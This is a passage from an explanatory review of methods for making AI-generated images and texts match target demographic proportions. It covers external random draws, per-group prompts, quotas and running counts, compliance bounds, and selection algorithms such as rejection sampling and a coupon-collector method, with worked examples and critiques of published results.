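A model can instead run Python's random number generator, which seems simpler but does not always give random results. When Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run code, the code usually did not set a seed, the number from which the generator starts. The sandbox seems to have started from the same state on every call, so the code returned the same "random" results. Telling the model to seed the generator with the current time fixed this for Gemini 3 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 did not always comply. Even with this fix, calls made at almost the same moment could produce biased results.

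### Making the draw outside the model

The most dependable method in these experiments was to supply the randomness from outside the model. Gu and colleagues put a new random number in each prompt and asked the model to convert it into a choice. Given 0.639 and seven colours, for example, the model divided the range from 0 to 1 into seven equal parts and correctly returned the fifth colour, purple. With this method, Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters or more passed statistical tests of whether they chose each option equally often, and larger ones could also use the number to sample from more complicated distributions.

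If software outside the model already supplies the random number, it can also choose the group and name it in an attribute-specific prompt. The user can then check every output against its prompt. If there is no target, a model can first generate proportions or a full list for the user to review, and the software can draw from that. Özkan recommends a similar method for simulated survey respondents, in which one call obtains the distribution and code then assigns an answer to each respondent.

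This evidence applies directly to image generation only when a language model writes the image prompts. Zhao and colleagues tested this case by having six models each write 1,000 prompts, one per call, for pictures of a person in a coat. The instructions gave US Census proportions for gender and for race or ethnicity, but the prompts systematically departed from those proportions. A chatbot that rewrites a user's request for an image model could fail in the same way.

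The evidence about the image model itself is indirect. A diffusion model starts from random noise, which does not depend on a language model's logits. But nothing in that process guarantees that the phrase "with equal probability" will make half of the noise patterns produce pictures of women. Only counts of finished pictures can show whether it does, and Jiang and colleagues report some from their tests of sampling instructions on image models.

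## Assigning a group to each prompt to meet a target

A user who wants pictures of 25 female and 25 male doctors can send 25 prompts for "a woman working as a doctor" and 25 for "a man working as a doctor". Attribute-specific prompts like these leave neither the choice of group nor the meaning of a word like "diverse" to the image model. This is the strongest form of prompting, but the user may still choose poor proportions, and some pictures may show a different group from the one in the prompt.

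### Dividing a batch among groups

Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, built a system that works in four steps:

1. The user enters a prompt, such as "A full-color headshot of a doctor", and picks a type of target: equal shares, statistics for a country or the world, or proportions of the user's own.
2. GPT-4o lists demographic groups with their proportions, its sources and a confidence score.
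3. Software divides the batch among the groups. If group $i$ has a target share of $q_i$ and the batch has $N$ pictures, the group gets about $q_i N$ of them.
4. GPT-4o writes a prompt for each group, such as "a doctor who is Asian", and the image model draws the pictures.

In one example, the language model returned 55.2% White, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% "Other" for doctors, with a confidence of 0.82. In a batch of 50, these shares come to 27.6, 9.85, 2.9 and 9.65 pictures. Rounding each to the nearest whole number gives 51 pictures, one too many. If the software instead rounds each number down and gives the leftover pictures to the groups with the largest fractional parts, the result is 27, 10, 3 and 10.

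Some prompts, such as "a smiling person", have no relevant statistics. The system then defaults to equal shares of six skin types.

Nizam and Davis tested three targets. The uniform target gives every group on GPT-4o's list the same share of the pictures. The intermediate target is halfway between the uniform one and GPT-4o's proportions, so in the example 40.1% of the doctors would be White and 15.4% would be Black. The extreme target gives most of the pictures to one group. Nizam and Davis included it to see how far the prompts could push the mix, and don't recommend it as fair.

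### Results by occupational status

The main test covered 30 occupations, ten each of high, moderate and low prestige. Realistic Vision 5.1, a photorealistic variant of Stable Diffusion, generated 50 pictures per occupation for the neutral prompt and 50 for each target. Nizam and Davis repeated the uniform condition on SDXL Turbo, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and DALL·E 2. All four models date from 2023 or earlier.

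The prompts named racial or ethnic groups, but the annotator measured skin tone. Software found the face in each picture, calculated an angle from its colours, and converted that angle to one of the six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use. Nizam and Davis then grouped the types as light, medium or dark. They chose skin tone because it is visible in a picture, and nobody can reliably infer race from appearance.

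Their error measure is the sum of squared differences between the observed shares $p_i$ and the target shares $q_i$:

$$\sum_i (p_i-q_i)^2$$

With a target of one-third for each skin-tone group, the error is 0 for a perfect match and 0.67 if every picture falls in one group. A split of 50%, 25% and 25% gives an error of 0.042. The table shows the errors for the neutral prompt and then for the uniform target.

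| Image model | High-status jobs | Moderate-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic Vision 5.1 | 0.179 → 0.023 | 0.122 → 0.027 | 0.087 → 0.039 |
| SDXL Turbo | 0.313 → 0.012 | 0.110 → 0.020 | 0.019 → 0.007 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.056 → 0.014 | 0.041 → 0.020 | 0.020 → 0.003 |
| DALL·E 2 | 0.037 → 0.017 | 0.027 → 0.003 | 0.024 → 0.0002 |

The error fell in every row. On Realistic Vision, the share of high-status workers with one of the two darkest skin types rose from under 2% to 30%. Low-status jobs on that model improved least. They had the smallest error before the intervention and the largest after it, close to the error a 50/25/25 split would have.

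The remaining errors are hard to interpret because the target and the measurement use different categories. Even if the prompts request equal numbers of White, Black, Asian and Indian people and the model follows every prompt, the pictures might not divide evenly into light, medium and dark skin. Part of the gap for low-status jobs could come from the model not following prompts, and part from the choice of groups. Nizam and Davis don't report the share of pictures that show the requested group, which would separate these two causes.

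The scores probably also pool the ten occupations in each status group, because separate scores for ten sets of about 50 pictures would almost never average an error as low as 0.0002. If they do, opposite skews in different occupations may have cancelled out.

Some of the published numbers are inconsistent. Nizam and Davis's skin-type shares for high-status jobs before the intervention imply an error of at least 0.23, but their table lists 0.179. Their percentage improvements for DALL·E 2 also don't match the errors they report for it. The changes on the other models are large enough that the direction of the result is still clear.

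The intermediate target produced an intermediate mix, averaging 48% light, 26% medium and 26% dark for high-status jobs. For the extreme target, 80% of the prompts were for Black people, 10% for Indian people, 5% for White people and 5% for Asian people. In a batch of 50 pictures, 43 had the darkest skin type. Only 40 of the prompts were for Black people, so at least three of those 43 came from prompts for another group. No picture had either of the next two darkest types. The prompts changed the mix, but the model drew a narrower range of skin tones than people in those groups have.

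The match was closer when the target was a set of skin types. For prompts such as "a person suspected of a crime", the neutral pictures skewed towards darker skin. When the target was equal shares of the six types, each type came within 2 percentage points of 16.7%.

Image models may follow some group names much better than others. On the same occupations, Bansal and colleagues' earlier method produced dark skin in 77% to 93% of the pictures, depending on job status. Nizam and Davis suggest, but didn't test, that captions in the training data often mention dark skin but seldom light skin, so a prompt for dark skin has a strong effect and one for light skin has little. They also write that dividing the batch ensures the target "is met regardless of the model's internal tendencies", which can't be right if models respond so unevenly.

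### Which target to choose

A system like this can aim for any proportions, so someone has to decide which ones are appropriate. In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) prompted six language models 30 times each to create a CEO in the United States, and women made up 77% to 100% of each model's characters. The target could be women's share of actual US chief executives (33.0%), their share of US residents (49.8%) or an equal split (50.0%). All six models exceeded all three figures, but a model that produced 50% women would meet the equal split and almost exactly match the resident share, while exceeding the share of actual chief executives by 17 points.

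**Equal shares** need no statistics, and they give every group on the list a visible place. They suit a researcher who needs enough pictures of each group to compare them. The main objection is that the result depends on which categories are on the list. Asian people get 25% of the pictures if they are one of four categories, but 33% if East, South and Southeast Asian are three of nine. Zheng and colleagues add that equal shares give people unequal weight, because each member of a small group counts for more than each member of a large one.

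**Workforce statistics** are a sensible target when pictures of a job should reflect the demographics of the people who do it, as in a simulation of a labour market or a picture of a typical hospital ward. Generators don't meet this target by default. According to the survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* found that only 8 of 43 occupations fell within 5% of US workforce figures.

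Zheng and colleagues object that the make-up of a workforce partly results from discrimination and unequal access to training, and that accurate statistics can't establish that pictures should reproduce those effects. A picture can also show a CEO's work accurately whatever the CEO's gender. They accept workforce figures as a target only when someone has a separate reason to reproduce the workforce. That seems right for a stock photo of "a CEO", but a user who wants a realistic office may well have an unstated reason to do so.

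**Population shares** give each person equal weight, and the target stays the same for every job. When a prompt names a place, Zheng and colleagues favour using the population shares of its residents. They argue that "in the United States" identifies the public that the characters represent, while "CEO" only specifies what the character does. They acknowledge that the wording can be read differently. Most image prompts don't name a place. OpenAI used the world's population as its reference in 2022, but that target doesn't depend on where the user lives. Small groups also rarely appear. A group with a 1% share would be missing from about 60% of random sets of 50 pictures.

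**A user's own target** can serve a purpose that no official table covers, such as matching the patients of one clinic. A user can also set a target that excludes a group entirely, a risk that Nizam and Davis acknowledge. Recording the target lets anyone with access to the record see the exclusion, but doesn't prevent it.

The choice between equal shares and population shares matters little for gender, where the two are nearly the same, but much more for race, religion and sexual orientation. For these three attributes, Zheng and colleagues scored the same texts against both targets using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 to 1. Switching targets changed the score for a given place, role and format by 0.28 to 0.36 on average, depending on the model. The overall scores changed far less (from 0.56 to 0.49 for GPT-5.6, for example) because some scores rose while others fell. A good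 overall score against one target is therefore weak evidence that the texts fit another.

### Taking the proportions from a language model

Looking up statistics for every prompt takes time, and Nizam and Davis have GPT-4o do it. If its figures are wrong, the system will steer the pictures towards the wrong target, and an audit against that target won't reveal the mistake. An error as large as the one Jang and colleagues found in GPT-4o's estimates of survey answers would put 22 of every 100 pictures in the wrong group, even if the image model followed every prompt.

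Nizam and Davis reduce the risk of errors in GPT-4o's figures by recording its sources and confidence score. But the score comes from the same model as the figures, and a cited source helps only if someone checks that it contains those figures. Nizam and Davis acknowledge that errors can still affect the pictures.

Official figures can also be hard to convert into targets. In US labour statistics, Hispanic workers may be of any race, so the percentages for White, Black, Asian and Hispanic workers can add up to more than 100%. Software can rescale them to 100%, but the result no longer matches the workforce exactly. A category such as "Other" is also a problem because it doesn't describe anyone specific for the image model to draw.

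The uniform target depends on the language model too. GPT-4o supplies the list of groups, so the target for White doctors is 25% if it lists four groups and 20% if it lists five. A user can avoid this by fixing the list and checking the figures once, then reusing them. The language model then only has to fit the group's name into the sentence.

### Counting the pictures as they appear

*DebiasPI* (Bonna, Huang and colleagues, 2024) adds a running count of the images still needed for each group. The method is meant for someone like a newspaper editor who needs illustrations and can't retrain the image model. The editor sets a quota for each group. For each headline, the image model picks a group from the list and draws the person. Software then identifies the group shown in the image and subtracts one from its quota. Once a quota reaches zero, the prompt instructs the model to stop using that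 group.

The software can identify the group from the image model's description of what it drew, or by using an external classifier that examines the picture. The two methods can give different counts. If the model describes a Black woman but the picture shows a white woman, only the classifier can detect the error.

Bonna and colleagues tested DALL·E 3 on 200 invented headlines about career success, such as "From School Janitor to Esteemed School Superintendent". With no intervention, 98.5% of the people in the images were men and about 90% were white. With the running count, a batch of 50 contained five or six people from each of nine racial groups. Another batch, with a target of 90% women, contained 45 women and 5 men, which an external classifier confirmed.

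The evidence for race is weaker. Bonna and colleagues name external classifiers for gender, age and skin tone but none for race, so the only evidence for the even racial split seems to be the model's own report. They also say that one test met its target of 90% white people exactly, but only 40 of its 50 pictures (80%) showed white people.

They then removed the count to see what it contributed. When the prompt listed "male" and "female" without proportions, 71% of the people were men. When it added "50%" to each, the figure was 56% of 200 pictures. A fair coin would miss an even split by that much about one time in ten, so this prompt may have worked fairly well by itself. For race, a request for equal shares still left Indigenous, Southeast Asian and Pacific Islander people under-represented. (DALL·E 3 drew five pictures per request in these tests, which may have helped it to vary them.)

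Attributes that the prompt didn't target changed as well:

- **Gender.** Listing racial groups brought the share of men down to 54%, and requesting equal shares of those groups brought it to 52%.
- **Skin tone.** In the test with a list of nine racial groups, all the people had medium-brown skin. This casts some doubt on the even racial split, since a viewer might not see nine distinct groups in those pictures.
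- **The palest skin.** Even when the target leaned heavily towards light skin, DALL·E 3 never produced the four palest of the ten shades on the scale that Bonna and colleagues used. No quota can help if the model doesn't draw the group.

Balancing two attributes at once was also harder. When the prompt had lists for both gender and race, with no running count, the racial mix was further from equal shares than when it had a list for race alone.

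Sometimes the group applied to only part of a picture. In an earlier test, 93 of 200 pictures had two panels, showing the person before and after their success. In 14 of these, the person's skin tone differed between the panels, and it was always lighter after the success. A picture like that could count towards a quota for Black people while reinforcing the stereotype that the editor wanted to avoid.

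A running count also lets the model choose which group to match with each headline until the quotas run out. It could assign women to the headlines about teachers and men to those about executives, and still produce 25 of each. Early headlines will tend to get the groups the model defaults to, and later ones whatever is left. Bonna and colleagues suggest splitting a large job into smaller batches with the same proportions, which limits this ordering effect. Randomly assigning groups to headlines before generation avoids both problems.

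### Fitting the group into the sentence

Programs can make mistakes when adding a group's name to a prompt. *PreciseDebias* (Clemmer, Ding and Feng, 2024) gives the example of "A construction worker stands next to a white truck". A simple program that searches for racial terms finds "white", treats the prompt as already specifying a race, and leaves it unchanged. Another program identified a person's name and produced "Hispanic Jim from accounting".

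Clemmer and colleagues trained a small language model, LLaMA-7B, to rewrite prompts instead. They measured how often it added each group, trained it further on the groups that fell short, and repeated this until the rates were close to the target. Because the random choice happens inside the model, changing the target requires more training, which would not be needed if the random draw were made outside the model.

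The researchers inspected the images themselves and found that Stable Diffusion generated the group named in the prompt for 98.2% of prompts for White people, 99.2% for Black people and 100% for Asian people, but only 92.5% (590 of 638) for Hispanic people. For gender, the rate was above 99%.

*FairT2I* (Sakurai, Koyama and Sato, 2026) uses a language model to detect which attributes of a prompt are likely to show bias. The user can edit the resulting table and set the odds for each attribute. Software then draws from those odds and adds the result to the prompt. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, with equal shares as the target, the straight-line distance from the target fell from 0.206 to 0.012 for gender but only from 0.391 to 0.186 for race.

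Any of these methods may also change parts of the picture other than the person. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025) tested whether naming a demographic group changes the look of everyday objects, using 8,000 pictures from five models. The size of the change depended on the group. In GPT Image 1, the pictures for the most affected group differed from the neutral ones about 60% more than those for the least affected group did. Nizam and Davis did not measure such side effects but list them as future work.

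### How compliance limits the error

If the requests follow the target exactly, the compliance rate sets a limit on how far the pictures can be from it. Let $c_i$ be the compliance rate for group $i$. The overall compliance rate is then

$$C=\sum_i q_i c_i$$

and the total variation distance between the pictures' proportions $p$ and the target $q$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)\le 1-C$$

This is because the requested groups have the target proportions, so only pictures that don't match their prompts can move the batch away from the target. Each mismatch removes one person from the requested group and adds one to another group. In a batch of $N$, this changes two shares by $1/N$ each, which adds at most $1/N$ to the total variation distance from the target. If 3% of the pictures are mismatches, the distance is at most 0.03.

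Suppose the target is half women and half men, and the model follows 95% of prompts for women and 99% of prompts for men. If every mismatch shows the other gender, the share of women is

$$0.5\times0.95+0.5\times0.01=0.48$$

The distance from the target is 0.02. The overall compliance rate is 97%, so the distance could be at most 0.03. It is smaller because some errors cancel out, for example when one prompt for a woman produces a man and another for a man produces a woman. If the model followed only 80% of prompts for each gender, the split would still be exactly even, but a user who needed a woman in a particular picture might not get one.

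This limit means that attribute-specific prompts are very effective when compliance is high. With Clemmer and colleagues' rates and equal shares of the four groups, the distance would be at most 0.025. But compliance has to be measured for each model, because Jiang and colleagues report that newer models, too, can draw a different group from the one requested.

A model can have a high overall compliance rate and still fail completely for a small group. If a group's target share is 4% and the model never draws it, overall compliance can still be 96%. Stable Diffusion, for example, never drew Black monks for Shin and colleagues. Combining attributes also lowers compliance. If a model gets gender right 99% of the time, race 95% and age 90%, and the errors are independent, only about 85% of the pictures will match on all three.

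The compliance rate also depends on the annotator. If a classifier mislabels some Hispanic people as white, the measured rate will be too low. If it tends to make the same mistakes as the image model, the rate will be too high.

A user who knows the rates can adjust the requests. In the example with 48% women, requesting women 52.1% of the time would bring the pictures to 50%:

$$0.521\times0.95+0.479\times0.01\approx0.50$$

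But the rates can differ between occupations and model versions, so the user would need a large sample for each. Bonna and colleagues instead use an external classifier to count the groups in the finished pictures, which corrects for mismatches without having to measure the rates beforehand. This can still fail near the end of a batch. If the last picture should show a woman but shows a man, the user has to discard it and try again.

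### Quotas and random draws

For a batch of pictures, a fixed quota is usually better than a random draw for each prompt. With a quota of 25 women and 25 men, the batch can miss the target only if the image generator doesn't follow the gender requested in some prompts. If software flips a fair coin for each of the 50 prompts, about 12% of batches will have fewer than 20 or more than 30 requests for women. If a batch covers several occupations, each should have its own quota where possible.

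A quota of half women and half men can't be met in a single picture of one person. A chatbot that answers one request at a time therefore has to choose the gender at random, and only the long-run proportions will match the target. A user who requests four pictures of doctors one at a time will get four of the same gender one time in eight, even if every picture shows the assigned gender.

Rounding can also exclude small groups from small batches. With the proportions Nizam and Davis obtained for doctors, a batch of five would have three White doctors, one Asian, one "Other" and no Black doctors. A user who always made five pictures at a time would never see a Black doctor, even though the target is 5.8%. With random draws, about 26% of batches would include at least one Black doctor. One compromise is to round every quota down and fill the remaining places at random, with odds that make each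 group's average share equal its target.

Quotas also make any two pictures in a set less likely to show the same group. In a set of four with a quota of two women and two men, a random pair has a one in three chance of showing the same gender, compared with one in two for independent draws at even odds. In a set of 50, the difference nearly disappears, since the chance with an even quota is 49%. The effect hardly matters for illustrations on a website, but it can distort a test that compares pairs of faces. Jiang and colleagues therefore define their target for the whole set of pictures, including how often each combination of groups should occur.

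## Selecting outputs from a larger batch, and what it costs

Output selection works on finished pictures, so it can use ones that don't match their prompts. If a prompt for a woman produces a man, the software can use that picture wherever it needs a man. Selection requires extra pictures, and the number depends on the source rates, the target and how closely the result has to match the target.

### Re-ranking image search results

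Image search engines faced a version of this problem before image generators did, because they also choose a few pictures from a larger pool. *Using Image Fairness Representations in Diversity-Based Re-ranking for Recommendations* (2018) scores each picture for relevance and fairness, with an adjustable balance between the two. *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* (2019) tested balanced selection on searches for occupations. On average, about 45% of the selected pictures went against the gender stereotype for the job, compared with about 30% in Google's results.

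*Mitigating Test-Time Bias for Fair Image Retrieval* (2023) uses a simpler rule. Software predicts the gender of the person in each picture, then fills half of the results with the most relevant pictures of men and half with the most relevant pictures of women. This guarantees balance only if the predictions are accurate.

Re-ranking can't add people who are not in the pool. In *Fairness in Image Search* (2023), about 72% of the pictures for "nurse" showed women. Re-ranking 100 pictures with that split could produce an even mix in only the first 56 places, because only 28 of the pictures would show men. A user with an image generator can make more pictures instead.

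(The term "post-processing" doesn't always mean selection. *FairImagen* (2025) has it in its subtitle, but the method changes the prompt's embedding inside Stable Diffusion, which requires access to the model's internals.)

### Enforcing limits as outputs arrive

*Conditional Fairness for Generative AIs* (Cheng, Ruess and colleagues, 2024) describes software that limits how long each group can be absent from a sequence of pictures. The software keeps a countdown for each group and resets it when the group appears. When countdowns run low, it adds words to the next prompt that require one of those groups. In the paper's example, with four ethnic groups and a limit of 50, the generator draws Asian business leaders until the other three countdowns reach 3. The software then requests the three missing groups one after another.

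The limit guarantees a maximum gap between appearances of each group, but it allows very uneven proportions. A sequence that repeats 47 Asian people followed by one person from each other group meets the limit of 50, even though 94% of the people are Asian. With two groups and a limit of 5, a set with 80% men passes if every fifth picture shows a woman. The guarantee also depends on the model following the added words, because the software monitors the outputs but can influence them only by changing the prompt.

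*Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) gives a stronger guarantee for a different kind of system, a classifier that accepts or rejects people. The "shield" is a program that can override the classifier, with a penalty for each change. It keeps the gap between two groups' acceptance rates below a threshold at the end of a fixed number of decisions. To minimize the total penalty, the researchers work backwards from the end, assigning an infinite penalty to any final gap above the threshold.

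The guarantee holds for every run, not just on average. Classifiers exceeded the threshold in 44% of cases without a shield and in none with one. Shielding usually reduced accuracy only slightly under this criterion. Accuracy fell much more in some tests that compared acceptance rates only among qualified people, and on German credit data it fell by more than 50 percentage points.

Staying within the threshold in each period doesn't guarantee staying within it overall. Suppose a company rejects all its applicants in one quarter, one from group A and 99 from group B, then accepts all its applicants in the next, 99 from A and one from B. The two groups' acceptance rates are equal in each quarter, but over both quarters they are 99% for A and 1% for B. Cano and colleagues' versions for repeated periods therefore need assumptions about how often each group appears.

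A shield can change a rejection into an acceptance, but it can only discard a finished picture of a man and request another, not turn it into a picture of a woman. *Counting Worlds Branching Time Semantics for post-hoc Bias Mitigation in generative AI* (Buda, Primiero and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formal logic for deciding when to discard pictures. The logic can express whether a series still fits the target and, if it does not, how many pictures to remove. For example, if nine of twelve pictures show men and three show women, an even set can keep at most six.

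Buda and colleagues illustrate the logic only with a toy example, and they calculate its probabilities by counting possible sequences as if all were equally likely. If the set already has two men and two women, two of the four possible sequences for the next two pictures keep it evenly split, so they give the chance as 1/2. But their generator produces 75% men, so if the pictures are independent, the chance is 2 × 0.75 × 0.25, or 37.5%.

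### When the source rates are known

Jiang and colleagues calculate how many calls to the model a user needs to match a target distribution, assuming that every call has the same source rates. They count the calls but not the cost of labeling, although every picture needs a label.

If the user knows the source rates, the best exact method is rejection sampling, which John von Neumann described in 1951. The software looks at one picture at a time and randomly keeps or discards it, with odds that depend on its group. Let $p_i$ be the source rate of group $i$ and $q_i$ its target share. The software keeps a picture from group $i$ with probability

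$$\frac{q_i/p_i}{\kappa},\qquad \kappa=\max_j\frac{q_j}{p_j}$$

If a generator produces 80% men and 20% women and the target is 50% each, the ratio $q_i/p_i$ is 0.625 for men and 2.5 for women, so $\kappa$ is 2.5. The software keeps every picture of a woman and a quarter of the pictures of men. Of 100 pictures, it keeps on average 20 of women and 20 of men, so it makes 2.5 calls to the generator for each picture returned.

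In general, selection takes an average of $\kappa$ calls per returned picture, and no exact method can use fewer. For example, if half the returned pictures must show women and each call produces a woman 20% of the time, the user needs an average of at least 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 calls per returned picture.

The group with the highest ratio of target rate to source rate determines $\kappa$, however many groups there are. In one of Jiang and colleagues' simulated settings, 16 groups all have source rates fairly close to the target, and $\kappa$ is only 1.33. In another, with four groups, $\kappa$ is 3.1 because one group has a source rate of 8% and a target of 25%.

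A user who doesn't know the source rates could estimate them from a pilot sample. Jiang and colleagues tested this in a simulation with eight groups, where exact matching with known rates took about 4.7 calls per output. With the most precise pilot they tried, the results were very close to the target, but the pilot alone took roughly 23,700 calls. This raised the total to 242 calls per output for a batch of 100 and 28 for a batch of 1,000. With the least precise pilot, the total was between 4.2 and 4.9 calls per output, about the same as with known rates, but the results were well off the target.

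### The collector algorithm

Jiang and colleagues' main algorithm gives exact results without estimating the source rates. They call it the "random demand coupon collector", after a classic problem about how many packets someone must buy to collect a full set of coupons. It has three steps:

1. The software draws a list of groups at random from the target, one for each picture wanted. For four pictures, the list might be woman, man, woman, woman.
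2. It calls the generator and annotates each picture until the pool contains enough pictures from every group on the list.
3. It fills each place on the list with a random picture from that group.

The result is exact because the software always returns the list it drew at the start. The source rates affect only how long this takes. The proportions would stay correct even if the provider changed the model partway through, as long as every group on the list kept appearing. Rejection sampling would produce the wrong proportions in that case because its odds would be out of date.

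Because step 3 chooses at random, the female doctors in the results look like those the generator normally draws. This preserves variety within each group, but also any stereotypes. If the generator's women are mostly young and its men mostly old, selecting an even gender split will make the set younger. To control age as well, the user has to include it in the categories.

For a single picture from the 80/20 generator, the software draws "man" half the time and needs 1.25 calls on average to get one. It draws "woman" the other half and needs 5. The average is 3.125, from the general formula for one output:

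$$\sum_i \frac{q_i}{p_i}=\frac{0.5}{0.8}+\frac{0.5}{0.2}=3.125$$

Jiang and colleagues prove that no exact algorithm can do better for one picture without knowing the source rates. Their proof concerns the runs that return a picture of a woman. If women made up more than 20% of all the pictures generated in those runs, a slight rise in the source rate of women would make the runs more common. The share of women returned would then depend on the source rate, so the algorithm would not be exact for every generator. Women must therefore make up exactly 20% of the pictures generated in those runs. Since each of these runs generates at least one picture of a woman, they take at least five calls on average.

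Larger batches are cheaper per picture, because men that the software generates while waiting for women can fill other places on the list:

| Pictures returned | Calls per picture (80/20 source, even target) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.13 |
| 2 | 2.88 |
| 4 | 2.68 |
| 10 | 2.54 |
| 100 | 2.50 |

The cost approaches that of rejection sampling with known rates. For any source rates and target shares, the collector's total excess over the best possible exact algorithm that doesn't know the rates is at most

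$$\sqrt{\sum_i m\,q_i\,\frac{1-p_i}{p_i^2}}$$

where $m$ is the number of pictures returned. This grows with the square root of $m$, so the excess per picture shrinks towards zero. A service that gets the same prompt many times could achieve a similar saving on single requests by storing unused pictures of men for later ones.

The software must not draw a new list just because a run is taking too long. Suppose it draws a gender for one picture, gives up after five calls without a match, and starts again with a new draw. It would find a man within five calls almost every time, but a woman only 67% of the time. Women would then make up about 40% of the results instead of 50%.

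### Stopping early

Exact matching can require a large pool, so Jiang and colleagues also developed two approximate versions of the collector. Both can stop before the pool contains everything on the list. If they do, they return a different list, drawn from the target but limited to lists the pool can supply.

The software judges the pool by calculating $\alpha$, the probability that a list drawn from the target could be filled from the pool. Suppose the user wants four pictures, each with even odds of showing a man or a woman, and the pool has eight men and two women. Of the 16 equally likely lists, 11 have no more than two women, so $\alpha$ is 11/16. For a given pool, the KL divergence of the returned list from the target is $-\ln\alpha$, which is 0.37 in this example, or 0.09 per picture. Adding one more woman to the pool raises $\alpha$ to 15/16 and lowers the divergence to 0.016 per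 picture.

The versions differ in when they stop:

- **At a tolerance.** The software stops when $-\ln\alpha$ falls to a level set by the user, or earlier if it completes the original list. This guarantees that the average result is close enough to the target, but the number of calls can vary widely.
- **At a budget.** The software stops after a fixed number of calls, or earlier if it completes the list. This guarantees a maximum cost, but the distance from the target depends on the source rates.

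In large batches, the tolerance version has nearly the lowest possible cost for a given KL divergence. If $\delta$ is the tolerance per output, the cost per output approaches

$$\min_{r:\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r\|q)\le\delta}\;\max_i\frac{r_i}{p_i}$$

Here $r$ is a mix close enough to the target to be acceptable, and the formula finds the cheapest such mix to collect. For the 80/20 generator and an even target, some of the options are:

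| Mix returned (men/women) | KL divergence per output | Calls per output |
|---|---|---|
| 80/20 | 0.193 | 1.00 |
| 70/30 | 0.082 | 1.50 |
| 65/35 | 0.046 | 1.75 |
| 60/40 | 0.020 | 2.00 |
| 50/50 | 0 | 2.50 |

The savings come from returning too few women. A divergence of 0.046 sounds small, but it corresponds to a set with 65% men.

The same thing happens in Jiang and colleagues' simulation with eight groups. The source rates range from 3% to 20%, and the targets from 9% to 15%. Without selection, the KL divergence is about 0.19 per output. The approximate versions reduce it to below 0.05 with 1.85 to 2.18 calls per output, less than half as many as exact matching requires. Jiang and colleagues call this a substantial reduction, which is reasonable for the distribution as a whole.

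The smallest group, with a source rate of 3% and a target of 14%, does much worse. At 1.85 calls per output, a batch of 100 takes 185 calls, which produce 5.6 pictures of that group on average. At 2.18 calls per output, the average is 6.5. No selection rule can return more pictures than the calls produce, so the group gets less than half of its target share. A user who cares most about the smallest group should check its share directly or make the extra calls needed for exact matching.

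The choice of distance measure also affects what counts as a good approximation. If the user sets a tolerance of 0.1 for the total variation distance between whole batches, the method that needs the fewest generator calls in large batches is to run the exact collector 90% of the time and return the generator's first pictures unchanged the other 10%. For the 80/20 generator, this takes about 2.35 calls per output, but one user in ten would get a set that is about 80% men. Jiang and colleagues point out that this rule gives no control over individual runs, which is why their own versions assess the pool that the software has collected.

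### What selection cannot do

Jiang and colleagues prove limits that apply to any method of selecting from a generator's outputs.

**The number of calls needed per output grows without limit as a group becomes rarer.** For a group with source rate $p_i$ and target share $q_i$, exact matching takes at least $q_i/p_i$ calls per output, even if the user knows the rates. With a target of 50% women, the minimum is 50 calls if women make up 1% of the generator's pictures, and 500 if they make up 0.1%. Changing the prompt may take far fewer calls. If a different prompt raised the source rate from 1% to 20%, the minimum would fall from 50 calls to 2.5.

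**A fixed budget of calls almost never gives exact results unless the user knows the source rates.** Suppose the budget is ten calls for one picture from the 80/20 generator. About 11% of the time, all ten pictures show men. The software can make up for this by choosing a woman 56% of the time when the pool has both, so that women make up half the results overall. But that figure is right only if women make up 20% of the source. If they made up 10%, the same rule would return women only 36% of the time. A rule with a fixed budget can be exact for a few source rates, but the chance that a randomly chosen set of rates is among them is zero.

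**Selection can't add a group that the generator never produces**, such as female popes. The exact collector would run forever if its list included that group, and the problem might not show up in the budget version's score. If a group with a 4% target share were missing from every batch and the other groups were in the right proportions, the KL divergence would be only 0.041 per output, which is better than the 0.05 in the simulation with eight groups.

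A generator can also produce pictures outside all the target categories, such as a picture with no person in it. The software discards these, so it needs more calls to the generator. If the number of calls is fixed, it could run out before it has enough usable pictures.

### Matching one batch or the distribution over many batches

A fixed quota and independent random draws can have the same average proportions but different joint distributions (the probabilities of each possible set of pictures). In sets of four with an even gender target, a quota always gives two women and two men, while independent draws do so only three-eighths of the time.

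The difference is larger with more groups. For example, if a batch has 16 pictures and the target is equal shares for 16 groups, a method that matches the proportions in every batch returns one person from each group. With independent draws, this would happen in about one in 880,000 batches, and an average of 7.5 of the 120 possible pairs of people would share a group.

Jiang and colleagues use independent draws as the target in their experiments, which suits tests that compare pairs of faces, but the collector algorithm works with any joint distribution. To get fixed proportions, the user can restrict the lists in step 1 to those with the right number from each group. This can also take slightly fewer calls. To get one man and one woman from the 80/20 generator, the collector needs 5.25 calls on average, compared with 5.75 for two independent draws.

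Many different joint distributions can satisfy the same limits on gaps or proportions, such as those in Cheng et al. and Cano et al.

### When the annotator makes mistakes

The guarantees described so far apply to the annotator's labels. If the labels are wrong, the pictures can be far from the target even when the labels match it exactly.

Suppose an annotator mislabels 10% of men as women and 10% of women as men. The 80/20 generator produces 100 pictures. The annotator labels 26 of them as women, but only 18 of those show women, and the other eight show men. It labels 74 as men, and two of those show women. If the software returns equal numbers of pictures with each label, the true share of women is

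$$0.5\times\frac{18}{26}+0.5\times\frac{2}{74}=0.36$$

An annotator that is right 90% of the time leaves the set 14 percentage points short of an even split. The shortfall is larger than the 10% error rate because the source contains so many men that even the small share mislabelled as women makes up much of the group labelled as women.

Jiang and colleagues correct for this with a confusion matrix, a table of how often each label corresponds to each true group. Let $C_{ij}$ be the probability that a picture with label $j$ truly shows group $i$. The user needs target shares $u$ for the labels that produce the right true shares:

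$$Cu=q$$

In the example, the software should return 71% pictures labelled as women and 29% labelled as men:

$$0.71\times\frac{18}{26}+0.29\times\frac{2}{74}\approx0.50$$

This takes about 2.7 calls per output in large batches. Without the correction, it would take only 1.9, so the errors also make the target seem easier to reach than it is.

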